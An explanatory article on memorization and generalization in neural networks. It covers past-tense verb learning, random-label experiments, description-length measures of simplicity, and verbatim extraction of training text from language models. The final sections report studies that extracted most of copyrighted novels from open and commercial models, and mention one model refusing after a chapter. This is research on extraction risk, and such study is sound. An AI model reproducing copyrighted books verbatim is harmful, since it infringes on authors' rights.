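# Memorization of training data alongside generalizing circuits in large models

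## What do memorization, generalization and simplicity mean for a neural network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts with random weights and changes them in small steps until the function's outputs match a set of examples. The network generalizes if it then gives correct answers for inputs outside that set. It memorizes if it stores answers that it could not have worked out from the other examples. Modern networks, including language models, do both, although learning theorists long treated the two as competing.

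In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland trained a small network to turn the sound of a verb's stem into the sound of its past tense. They used 420 common verbs, 84 of them irregular. "Go" was one of the first ten, and "went" was the hardest answer to learn because it can't be predicted from the sound of "go". By the end of training, the network made almost no errors on the 420 verbs and put the correct regular ending on most of the regular verbs it hadn't seen before.

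Critics rightly pointed out that it still failed on many English verbs. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) revisited the problem with a modern network and 4,039 verbs, 168 of them irregular. They trained the network on a random 80% of the verbs and kept 10% for a final test.

| Verbs | Correct on verbs seen in training | Correct on unseen test verbs |
|---|---|---|
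| Regular | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| Irregular | 97.6% | 28.6% |
| All | 99.8% | 95.1% |

Whenever this network got an unseen irregular verb wrong, it had applied the regular rule, as in "throwed". In *Are we there yet?*, Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019) repeated the training from many different random starting weights and again found near-perfect accuracy on the training verbs, with the regular ones learned quickly and the irregular ones more slowly. They disagreed with Kirov and Cotterell about a separate question, whether the network's guesses about invented verbs resemble people's.

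Researchers agree that a single network can hold both a rule and a list of exceptions, but they interpret the list differently. On one view, stored detail is a sign that training found a bulky solution and missed a simpler one. On the other, the simplest solution to such data already contains the detail. For example, a grammar of English with only the regular past-tense ending would be shorter than a real one, but it would be wrong about "go", so any complete account of the verbs has to list "went". A network that stored "walked", "talked" and "jumped" one by one would be storing detail it didn't need, because the rule already covers them. Choosing between these views requires a way to tell which answers a network has stored and a way to measure how simple a solution is.

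### Fitting old examples and predicting new ones

Training lowers the training loss, which measures how badly the network's outputs match the training examples, but users care about how the network performs on new examples. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, sets out the standard distinction between the share of mistakes on the training sample (the training error) and the expected share on fresh examples from the same source. Researchers estimate the latter with the test error, which they measure on data held out of training. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error.

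The gap for Kirov and Cotterell's network averaged 4.7 percentage points over all verbs, but it was 1 point for regular verbs and 69 points for irregular ones.

A network interpolates its data when it fits every training example exactly, including any noisy or mislabeled ones. The verb networks came close but could not have fit every example, because they work from sound alone and so must give the same past tense to verbs that sound the same. Corkery and colleagues give the example of "write" and "right", whose past tenses are "wrote" and "righted".

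A circuit is a part of a network that carries out an identifiable computation. A network might have one circuit for the "-ed" rule and another for looking up "went", like the separate mechanisms that the linguists Steven Pinker and Alan Prince proposed for the human mind. Accuracy figures alone can't show whether it does. Rumelhart and McClelland held that their network stored all its verbs in one shared set of connections, with no separable entry for any irregular form, and Kirov and Cotterell declined to say whether theirs had one route or two. "Rule" and "exception" describe these networks' behavior without specifying the mechanism behind it.

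### When has a network memorized a label?

High accuracy on training examples is poor evidence of memorization, since a network that had learned only the rule would also get "walked" right. What matters is whether the network needed to see that particular example. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this thought into a definition, as a step towards a theorem about when low error requires memorizing rare examples:

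mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without example i]

Here A is the training procedure, S is the dataset, xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ is its label in the dataset, and h is the trained model. The formula uses probabilities because different random starting weights lead to different models. Feldman considers a label memorized when the difference exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 0.5.

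To see how the formula works, suppose a researcher trains 100 networks on a large set of animal photos. For each photo under study, the researcher then trains another 100 networks on the same set without that photo.

- The first photo shows an ordinary tabby, and its label is "cat". Of the networks that trained on it, 99 output "cat". Of the networks that did not, 98 still output "cat", because the set contains thousands of similar cats. The score is 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, and the networks have not memorized the label.
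- The other photo also shows an ordinary tabby, but somebody labeled it "dog" by mistake. Of the networks that trained on it, 95 reproduce the "dog" label. Without it, only 2 do. The score is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93, which is memorization by any reasonable threshold.

The formula does not account for whether the label is true. The correct past tense of "throw", "threw", would also score high, because a network that was not trained on the pair outputs "throwed". The training data may give a network no way to distinguish a correct exception from a wrong label. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) study data in which a rule produces most labels and the rest are random. They observe that the training data look exactly like data with ordinary label noise. The random labels count as facts only because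 the researchers later test whether the network can recall them.

Whether an example is an exception also depends on the other examples in the training data. Kirov and Cotterell's network had never seen "sling" but still produced "slung", apparently by analogy with "fling" and "cling". An irregular verb needs little memorization if the network has seen enough similar irregular verbs.

Feldman's label memorization score, averaged over the whole dataset, equals the generalization gap in expectation, apart from a usually negligible correction for training on one example fewer. The first term of the score averages to the network's accuracy on its training examples. The second term averages to accuracy on fresh data, because each example is new to the model that labels it. The difference is training accuracy minus test accuracy, which is the same as test error minus training error. On this reading,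 the 69-point gap for irregular verbs is a rough estimate of how much of that list the network had to store, and the 1-point gap for regular verbs suggests that it stored hardly any of them individually.

### When has a language model memorized a text?

Language models can also repeat their training text. Verbatim memorization means that a model can reproduce a training passage exactly. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses the common test, which gives the model the opening of a training passage and checks whether it outputs the exact continuation. Approximate memorization is a looser definition that also counts near-copies. Extraction means recovering training text from a model by such prompting, and it requires checking that the text was in the training data.

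Correctly completing a training text does not by itself show that a model memorized it. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin et al., 2025) gives the example of a training text that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and then states the 31-digit answer. A model that can multiply might produce all 31 digits without ever having read them. It might also finish a sentence that counts from one to twenty, or the second half of a proverb, without having seen that particular text. If a model could predict the continuation from everything else it has learned, producing it is no evidence that the model stored this passage.

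Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, measured how often a model can complete passages that were deleted from its training data. They trained language models from scratch and collected the training passages that each model could complete, meaning that it produced the next 25 tokens (words or pieces of words) exactly when given the first 25. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch on the rest. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. For those completed passages that the team looked up, the original data always contained near-duplicates that the deletion had missed. When the team instead deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the new model completed only about 1% of the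 passages, and these tended to be simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals.

The 40% mostly reflects repetition on the web, and only a small remainder looks like generalization. Much of the repeated text is boilerplate. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment on another model, many of the memorized passages were software licences and similar stock text.

Label memorization can therefore occur without verbatim memorization, and vice versa. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) applies Feldman's comparison to text, using models that trained on a passage and models that did not. Even if a model can recite a licence perfectly, a licence that appears ten thousand times scores near zero, because removing one copy leaves 9,999. A model can also learn a rare fact from a single document, and so depend heavily on that document, without being able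 to reproduce any of its sentences.

### Simplicity as length

The most exact measure of simplicity in this debate is description length, the number of bits needed to write something down in a given code. If a string of 1,000 binary digits repeats 01 from start to end, the program "write 01 five hundred times" reproduces it exactly, and the program would be almost as short for a string of a million digits. If the digits instead record 1,000 coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will reproduce it. There are 2^1000 such strings but fewer than 2^990 programs shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits.

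The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant, which hardly matters for very long objects but can matter a lot for short ones. No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers use the best compression they can find, which gives an upper bound.

A two-part code describes data by stating a model and then whatever the model leaves unexplained. Suppose three digits of the alternating string are flipped. The new string can be described as "write 01 five hundred times, then flip digits 17, 402 and 880". Each position adds only about ten bits, since 2^10 is just over 1,000, so this rule with stored exceptions is far shorter than a copy of all 1,000 digits.

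*A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) writes the total description length for a network as |H| + |D:H|, where |H| is the number of bits needed to describe the network and |D:H| is the number needed to describe the data given the network. The data term is the usual training loss expressed as a code length. If the network gives the right answer probability p, a suitable code uses −log₂ p bits for that answer, which is one bit when p is 1/2 and about ten when p is 1/1000. Ordinary training reduces |D:H| but doesn't penalize |H|. Memorizing an exception shortens the description of the data but lengthens the description of the network, so the total falls only if storing the exception takes fewer bits than it removes from the data term.

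Code lengths also avoid the problem of the 31-digit answer. Morris and colleagues measure memorization by counting how many more bits a trained model saves on a text than a good general model of such texts, which serves as a reference. A reference model that can do arithmetic already predicts the digits of 2 to the power of 100, so a trained model that predicts them too saves no extra bits, and the measure records no memorization.

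### Simple functions, simple weights and simple classes

"Simple" can describe the function a network computes, its weights, or the class of functions from which training picks one. A network can be simple in one sense but not in another, so arguments that switch between senses are flawed.

Classical learning theory measures the complexity of a class of functions, usually by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Sterkenburg stresses that this kind of simplicity belongs to the class and not to any function in it. A class that contains a single function has VC dimension zero, however intricate that function is. The functions a large network can represent form a very rich class, which can fit even random labels, but that class also includes the function that answers "cat" to every input. *Deep neural networks have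 an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) concludes that the classical results favour small classes but give no reason to prefer the simpler of two functions that fit the data equally well.

The usual measure of simplicity for weights is the norm, which is roughly their overall size. Many training recipes include a penalty that keeps it small. But a small number can take many digits to write. Abudy and colleagues compare 0.1, which is 1/10, with 0.02234, which is smaller but needs a longer fraction, 1117/50,000. In principle, the digits of one tiny weight could encode an entire library.

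Their experiments suggest that the difference has practical effects, at least in very small networks. They started from networks that already solved simple formal languages perfectly, and let a search procedure modify them under various penalties. For strings of balanced parentheses, the perfect network took 113 bits to describe. The search ended with a network of the same 113 bits when it penalized description length, but with one of 1,140 bits when it penalized squared weights. The larger network fitted the training strings 4.2% better than the true grammar does, because it had learned chance features of the sample, and it was 10.7% worse than the optimum on the test strings. Description length has a drawback as a training target, however. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) notes that it changes irregularly as the weights change, whereas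 training by small steps needs a target that changes smoothly, as penalties on weight size do.

Under other conditions the norm and the description length nearly agree. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) considers networks that apply the same layers repeatedly and whose weights must come from a fixed grid of values. For a function f with Kolmogorov complexity K(f), the smallest norm that suffices to compute f, suitably scaled, approaches K(f) / log₂ K(f) as K(f) grows. Because of the grid, each weight can hold only a few bits, so most of the information has to lie in which connections are present. Specifying a connection takes a number of bits that grows with the logarithm of the network's size, so n connections carry about n log₂ n bits, and solving for n gives Musat's formula. The theorem concerns the smallest-norm network that computes a function, and training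 may well stop at one with a larger norm.

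## What does it show that networks can fit random labels?

The verb networks stored a short list of exceptions alongside a rule. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which every label is an exception. They trained ordinary image classifiers on standard datasets after replacing each label with a random one. The networks learned the random labels almost perfectly. This became the standard evidence that large networks can memorize, and it undermined the textbook account of why they generalize.

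### The randomization experiments

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photos in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 photos for training. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photos in 1,000 classes. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on six versions of such data:

- True labels: the original data.
- Partly corrupted labels: each label has a probability p of being swapped for a random class.
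- Random labels: every label is random.
- Shuffled pixels: one fixed rearrangement of the pixels applies to all images, in training and testing alike.
- Random pixels: each image gets its own rearrangement.
- Gaussian noise: random values, with the same mean and variance as the real images, replace the pixels.

The CIFAR-10 experiments used small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, which scan an image with small filters. They also used two plain networks in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. Each of the four had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, or at least 24 per training image. The ImageNet experiments used the larger Inception V3. The training settings were the same for random labels as for true ones. The table gives accuracies in percent for networks trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting.

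| Network and data | Training, true labels | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Plain, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 |
| Plain, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 99.53 | 59.80 | 95.20 | 0.11 |

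Networks trained on random labels did no better on new images than guessing, which would score 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet. Training took longer on random labels than on true ones, but only by a small constant factor.

The networks fitted the altered images too. They began to fit random pixels sooner than random labels, perhaps because two images of noise differ from each other more than two photos of cats do. With partly corrupted labels, they reached zero training error at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards the 90% expected from random guessing. At intermediate levels, a single network was therefore both learning from the valid labels and memorizing the invalid ones.

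Zhang and colleagues then switched on and off three common regularizers, which are changes to training that discourage complicated solutions. Weight decay penalizes large weights, dropout sets a random part of a layer's outputs to zero during training, and data augmentation trains on altered copies of each image, such as random crops. Random cropping and weight decay together raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.75% to 89.05%. On ImageNet, all three regularizers together raised it from 59.80% to 77.84%, and augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%. The regularizers helped, but the networks did far better than chance without them.

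Regularizers didn't reliably stop memorization either. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91.18% of the random ImageNet labels. On CIFAR-10, weight decay prevented AlexNet from fitting random labels but had almost no effect on the other three networks. Inception also fitted over 99% of the random labels with data augmentation, though it needed longer training and a different decay setting. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalization.

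### How few weights are enough?

Zhang and colleagues also proved a theorem about how small a memorizing network can be. Take any n distinct inputs, each consisting of d numbers, and any n labels. Some two-layer network with 2n + d weights outputs exactly those labels. It has the form

c(x) = w₁ · max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + wₙ · max(a·x − bₙ, 0)

and the construction has three steps.

1. Choose a direction a, which takes d weights, so that no two inputs have the same value of a·x. Each input now has its own position on a line.
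2. Choose n thresholds b₁, …, bₙ so that one threshold falls just before each position. A unit outputs zero for every input to the left of its threshold. The leftmost input therefore activates only unit 1, the next input activates units 1 and 2, and so on.
3. Choose the output weights from left to right. The weight w₁ gives the leftmost input its label. Then w₂ corrects the output for the next input without disturbing the leftmost one, for which unit 2 outputs zero. The remaining weights follow in the same way.

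Suppose three inputs sit at positions 1, 2 and 3, the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The output weights are then 2, −6 and 10. For the third input, the network computes 2 × 2.5 − 6 × 1.5 + 10 × 0.5 = 1, which matches its label.

For the CIFAR-10 images, which the team cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three color channels, 2n + d is 102,352, less than a tenth of the number of weights in the smallest network they trained.

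The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) measured how many examples networks can fit through training. They enlarged the training set until a network could no longer fit all of it, and checked that each training run had reached a minimum of the loss. With random labels, networks fitted far fewer examples than they had weights, though the number of examples they could fit grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights.

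### Why this broke the classical explanation

The classical explanation of generalization was that training picks from a simple class of functions, such as one with a small VC dimension. With enough data, training error is then close to true error for every function in the class at once. The full class for a large network is too rich for this, but training might reach only a small part of it. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) call this reachable part the effective capacity and define it as the set of all functions that a training procedure would produce on at least one dataset.

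Random labels ruled out the idea that the reachable part is simple:

1. Suppose that the reachable functions do form a simple class. Training error and true error must then be close for whichever function training returns, whatever the labels are.
2. When the labels are random, every function has a true error of 90% on CIFAR-10.
3. The training error should therefore also be near 90%.
4. The training error was zero, so the reachable functions do not form a simple class.
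5. The same procedure picks from the same functions when the labels are true, so the simplicity of the class can't explain why it generalizes there.

The argument also has a numerical form. The Rademacher complexity of a class measures how well its functions can match labels set by coin flips. It is close to 1 if some function in the class can match almost any such labeling. For problems with two classes, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give the standard bound, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ for m training examples:

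true error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2m)

When the complexity is close to 1, the bound allows any error up to 100% and so rules out nothing.

The same test applies to other proposed explanations. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021) points out that a quantity with the same value for true and random labels can't explain why a network generalizes with one and not the other. Uniform stability, which measures how much a training procedure's output can change when one example changes, fails this test because it is a property of the procedure and doesn't depend on the labels.

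The classical theorems are still true, but they don't explain the success of large networks. In *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain that guaranteeing good generalization under every possible data distribution requires a simple hypothesis class. A procedure without that guarantee may still do well on the distributions it is actually used on.

Sterkenburg and colleagues also give a short argument that applies whenever a network interpolates noisy data. Suppose the labels are so noisy that even the best possible classifier gets a share q of new examples wrong. An interpolating network has a training error of zero, so

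generalization gap = true error − 0 ≥ q

More data cannot shrink this gap below q, so no theorem that guarantees a gap near zero can apply to a procedure that always interpolates such data. For example, replacing half of the CIFAR-10 labels with random classes leaves 45% of all labels wrong, because one replacement in ten is correct by chance. Any network that fits all these labels has a gap of at least 45 points on new images with equally noisy labels.

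A network can have a large gap of this kind and still predict well. If the original labels were all correct, a network whose gap is exactly 45 points predicts as well as possible and would make no mistakes on correctly labeled images. It could do this by giving each wrong label only to the mislabeled image and images very close to it, and following the rule everywhere else.

### What changes when the labels make sense

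The randomization experiments left open whether networks treat real data the same way as noise. Arpit and colleagues found several differences. In one experiment, they trained a plain network for a single pass through the data from each of 100 random starts and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When noise replaced the images, error rates varied between examples no more than chance would predict. If the network stored examples one by one, they should all be about equally hard to learn, so the easy examples are evidence that it was using patterns they share.

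The team also replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. Meanwhile, the learned function became more complicated. For a growing share of held-out images, a change too small for a person to notice could flip the network's answer.

*Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning*, an overview of this research, offers an intuition for why networks learn patterns before they memorize random labels. Thousands of examples that share a pattern push the weights in a consistent direction, while only one example pushes them toward fitting any given random label.

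Later work found the same order in small language models. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained one on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. They scored the first digit of each answer. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct digit for nearly all the additions with wrong answers, although it had never seen the correct answers to them. It started to switch to the wrong digits only after step 5,000. By the end, it reproduced nearly all of the wrong digits while still adding new numbers correctly. Du and colleagues note that the order can be reversed, as in grokking, where test accuracy jumps long after training accuracy has become perfect.

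Arpit's team also qualified the finding about regularizers, reporting that dropout could greatly slow the memorization of random labels without lowering accuracy on real data. A regularizer that fails to prevent memorization may therefore still affect how much a network memorizes in a training run of ordinary length.

Real labels also take up less of a network's capacity. On a set of 20 million synthetic images in ten classes, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues found that convolutional networks could fit more correctly labeled images than they had weights, and far more than they could fit with random labels. Plain networks could not fit as many images as they had weights. Networks with a larger percentage advantage on real over random labels tended to generalize better. The correlation between this advantage and the generalization gap was −0.93 for convolutional networks and −0.87 for plain ones.

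Some correlation like this is almost inevitable, because a network that already classifies 90% of new images correctly has to store corrections for only about 100 of the next 1,000. If the labels are random and there are ten classes, it has to store about 900. The correlation is a useful check that the advantage comes from a learned rule, but it doesn't explain why the network learned that rule.

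The number of stored bits does not fully determine how hard labels are to fit. When Shwartz-Ziv's team merged the 100 classes of a similar dataset into fewer, real labels became easier to fit, but random labels became harder. The result for random labels is odd because each one takes 6.6 bits to record with 100 classes and only one bit with two. The team's explanation is that with few classes, random labels force the network to put many unlike images in the same class, against its tendency to group similar images together.

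Networks trained on true labels also differ in their weights from those trained on random labels. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the inner layers have low rank after training on true labels and much higher rank after training on random ones. A layer's rank is the number of independent directions its weights use. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 weights generally takes a million numbers to write down, but only about 20,000 if its rank is 10. By this measure, the networks that fit true labels are simpler.

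### What networks learn from random labels

A network that memorizes random labels still learns some structure from its inputs. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a convolutional network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 other images. It fitted the new images faster than a network that started from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random. Training tends to enlarge the weights, which can itself speed up later learning, but the advantage remained when the team scaled the weights back to their original size before the second round of training.

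They traced much of the advantage to the first layer, whose weights come to vary along the same directions as the images do. They proved this for idealized inputs with a symmetry argument. If a rotation leaves the distributions of the inputs and the random starting weights unchanged, training on random labels does not systematically favor one rotated version over another, so the trained weights must, on average, share the symmetries of the inputs. To test the explanation, the team drew new first-layer weights at random with the same statistics as the trained ones. In a small network, this recovered almost the whole advantage. The benefit therefore came from information about the images and did not require the memorized labels.

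With a different starting scale and number of random classes, the earlier training slowed later learning. Many units in the later layers had become so specialized that they stopped responding to new images. In both cases, the network ended with lower test accuracy on real labels than one trained from scratch.

When networks memorize random labels, their answers on new images depend on the random start of training. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 convolutional networks from different random starts on the same random labels. The networks agreed almost perfectly on the training images but gave confident, conflicting answers on new ones. Networks trained on true labels mostly agreed on new images as well, which shows that they learned much the same function despite their different starts.

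Attri and Guth also counted how many passes through the training images a network needed to fit 95% of the labels. For n images, the number was close to a + b/n, where a was about 10 for true labels and 35 for random ones, and b was about 75,000 for both. With random labels, that is roughly 59 passes for 3,125 images but only 36 for 50,000. They take this as evidence that networks do not memorize examples independently, though they leave the mechanism open. Multiplying the formula by n gives a total of an + b presentations, so a simple explanation may be that each image needs a fixed number of presentations, on top of a start-up number shared by all the images. The effect also depends on the set-up, since Arpit's team had found that plain networks needed more passes to fit larger sets of noise.

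### Being able to memorize and having memorized

Fitting random labels proves that a network can memorize its training set. It doesn't establish that the same network memorizes when the labels follow a rule, because random labels follow no rule. A network that had only stored the CIFAR-10 training labels would have to guess on new images and score about 10%, far below Inception's 85.75%.

Fitting random labels doesn't show that training misses simpler solutions. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 50,000 × log₂ 10, or 166,000 bits, and almost certainly no code could use far fewer. Any network that reproduces all the labels must contain about that much information about them. A stored list is therefore close to the simplest solution, although a trained network may well be much larger than it needs to be.

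Becker and colleagues looked for memorization in a network that was learning true labels. They attached an extra output layer to an ImageNet classifier and trained only that layer to predict a random label for each image. By the end of training, the layer got about 70% of the random labels right, but it failed when attached to an untrained network. They conclude that the classifier had memorized a substantial part of the dataset. But the classifier never received the random labels, so the extra layer must have stored them. The result shows that the classifier's internal features distinguish individual training images. The classifier would need such features to memorize the images' labels, but having them doesn't prove that it did.

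The table of accuracies gives a more direct estimate of memorization, because Feldman's label memorization score averages out to the generalization gap. With true labels and no regularizers, the gap on CIFAR-10 was 14 points for Inception and 48 for the plain network with three hidden layers. With random labels, it was about 90 points for both. Both networks could memorize the whole training set, but with true labels the plain network relied on memorization more than three times as much as Inception. Inception V3's gap on ImageNet was 40 points without regularizers and 14 with all three. These gaps do not measure how many of the memorized labels a better rule could have predicted, and how many belonged to images so unusual that their labels could not have been predicted from the rest of the dataset.

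## How much training text can be extracted word for word from language models?

Memorization is easier to observe in a language model than in an image classifier, because a language model can output the text it has stored. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites estimates that language models memorize between 0.1% and 10% of the sequences in their training data. The range is wide because the estimates come from different models, datasets and tests, and the choice of test alone can change the result fourfold.

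### How the tests work

The standard completion test uses training passages of 100 tokens. The first 50 form the prompt, and the model must reproduce the other 50 exactly. Some researchers use 32 tokens for each half. The model picks the most likely token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, so it gives the same output every time.

Greedy decoding misses a passage if a wrong token is even slightly more probable than the right one at any point. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) describe a 50-token passage from *The Great Gatsby* that Llama 1 13B, a Meta model with 13 billion weights, does not reproduce under greedy decoding. But chatbots usually draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, and with that setting the model outputs the exact passage about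 once in seven tries.

Probabilistic extraction measures this chance directly. For a prompt p and a continuation s made up of tokens s₁, …, s₅₀,

P(s | p) = P(s₁ | p) × P(s₂ | p, s₁) × … × P(s₅₀ | p, s₁, …, s₄₉)

One pass of the model over the passage gives all fifty factors, so no sampling is needed. The product is tiny unless nearly every factor is close to 1. If each token has a probability of 90%, the whole continuation has a probability of 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if the product is at least 0.1%, which requires a typical probability of about 87% per token.

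Both tests reject a continuation that differs from the original by one comma. Near-verbatim measures allow small differences, usually up to a fixed edit distance, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The near-verbatim probability of a passage is the total probability of all continuations within, for example, five edits. There are too many of these to add up one by one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than a trillion texts differ from a given 50-token passage in at most two places. Cooper and colleagues use a search that keeps the 20 most likely partial continuations at each step. The search can miss some variants, so its total is a lower bound. For the *Gatsby* passage the bound is 72%, five times the probability of the exact text.

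The team applied all four combinations to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, using 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in that data.

| Decoding | Exact match | Up to five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic | 1.42% | at least 2.57% |

### Model size, repetition and prompt length

Nicholas Carlini and co-authors did much of the early work. In 2019 they inserted invented secrets into training text and checked whether the trained model gave them higher probability than similar secrets that were not in the text. In 2021 they recovered real training text from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. In 2023 they found that the extraction rate for GPT-Neo models increases with model size, the number of times a passage occurs in the training data, and prompt length. Each tenfold increase in any of the three raised the rate by a roughly constant amount.

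The effect of model size on memorization varies a lot between model families. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (Chen, Han and Miyao, 2026) compared 20 models from six families, all with public training data, using 32-token prompts and continuations. Larger models memorized more within every family, but often not by much. From the same sample of training text, the 1-billion-weight Pythia model reproduced 8,368 passages and the 12-billion-weight model reproduced 10,647, or 27% more.

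Rates differed much more between model families, by up to a factor of 100. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, reproduced nearly 10% of its sampled passages, and the first generation of OLMo had the lowest rate. Much of this gap comes from the kind of text sampled. Pythia 12B reproduced 8,380 (2.8%) of the 300,000 passages sampled from the code-sharing site GitHub, but only 40 of the 300,000 from Wikipedia. More capable models didn't necessarily memorize a larger share. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 models of the same size, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its larger training set.

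Size has mattered more in some experiments with larger models. When Cooper and colleagues applied their near-verbatim search to *The Great Gatsby*, they could extract 240 passages from Llama 2 7B, 535 from the 13B model and 4,324 from the 70B model. *Democratizing AI* (2025) reports a similar jump when already trained models were trained further on a small set of documents. Models with 1 to 13 billion weights memorized less than 1% of the documents on average, even after up to six passes, while models with 70 billion weights memorized about 5% after one. These results don't follow a single curve as model size increases, so a rate measured on small models is a poor guide to the rate for large ones.

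Longer prompts also extract more text, up to a point. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tried prompts of 25 to 800 tokens on Llama 3.1 70B. For three of the four training books tested, the extractable share leveled off before it reached the whole book. For a novel published after the model's training, the share stayed at zero at every prompt length, apart from the copyright notice. Longer prompts therefore seem to help the model retrieve stored text, rather than just making any text easy to predict.

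The exact wording of the prompt also affects how much text can be extracted. In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) inserted, deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens in the prompts for memorized passages. The overlap between the model's output and the true continuation fell by 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A test may therefore fail because the prompt was a poor cue, even if the model has memorized the passage.

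The standard test prompts the model with a passage's true opening, which someone without the training data usually doesn't know. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) therefore treats this test as a loose upper bound on what an outsider could recover, and attacks that work without the training data as a loose lower bound. The probabilistic results weaken the upper bound, because an outsider who samples many times can recover passages that the greedy test misses.

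### Whole books

Memorization is uneven, which average rates don't show. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books used in training several models. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on 200 of these books. They tested a new 100-token window every ten characters and calculated each book's coverage, the share of its characters that fall within at least one extracted continuation. The table gives coverage of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, counting a continuation as extracted only if it has at least the stated probability.

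| Model | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 75.44% | 43.26% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 15.00% | 4.40% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.08% |

For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel in the same collection, coverage was below 0.4% for every model and threshold. Coverage is a looser measure than an ordinary extraction rate, because each character falls within many overlapping windows and counts as covered if any one of them is extracted. Both books were measured this way, so this can't explain the difference between them.

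For both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, though many exceeded 10%. The team chose half of the books by hand, including popular titles they expected the models to have memorized, so these proportions don't describe Books3 as a whole.

Extracting a book window by window is easier than extracting it in one go, because the model is given 50 correct tokens at the start of every window. The team therefore also gave Llama 3.1 70B just the first few words of *Harry Potter*, and it generated a near-perfect copy of the entire book.

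Commercial models can also reproduce training text nearly word for word. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. Newer models have since replaced all four. They measured how much of a book each model reproduced in long, nearly exact passages. For *Harry Potter*, the best run recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4.0% doesn't show how much of the book it had memorized.

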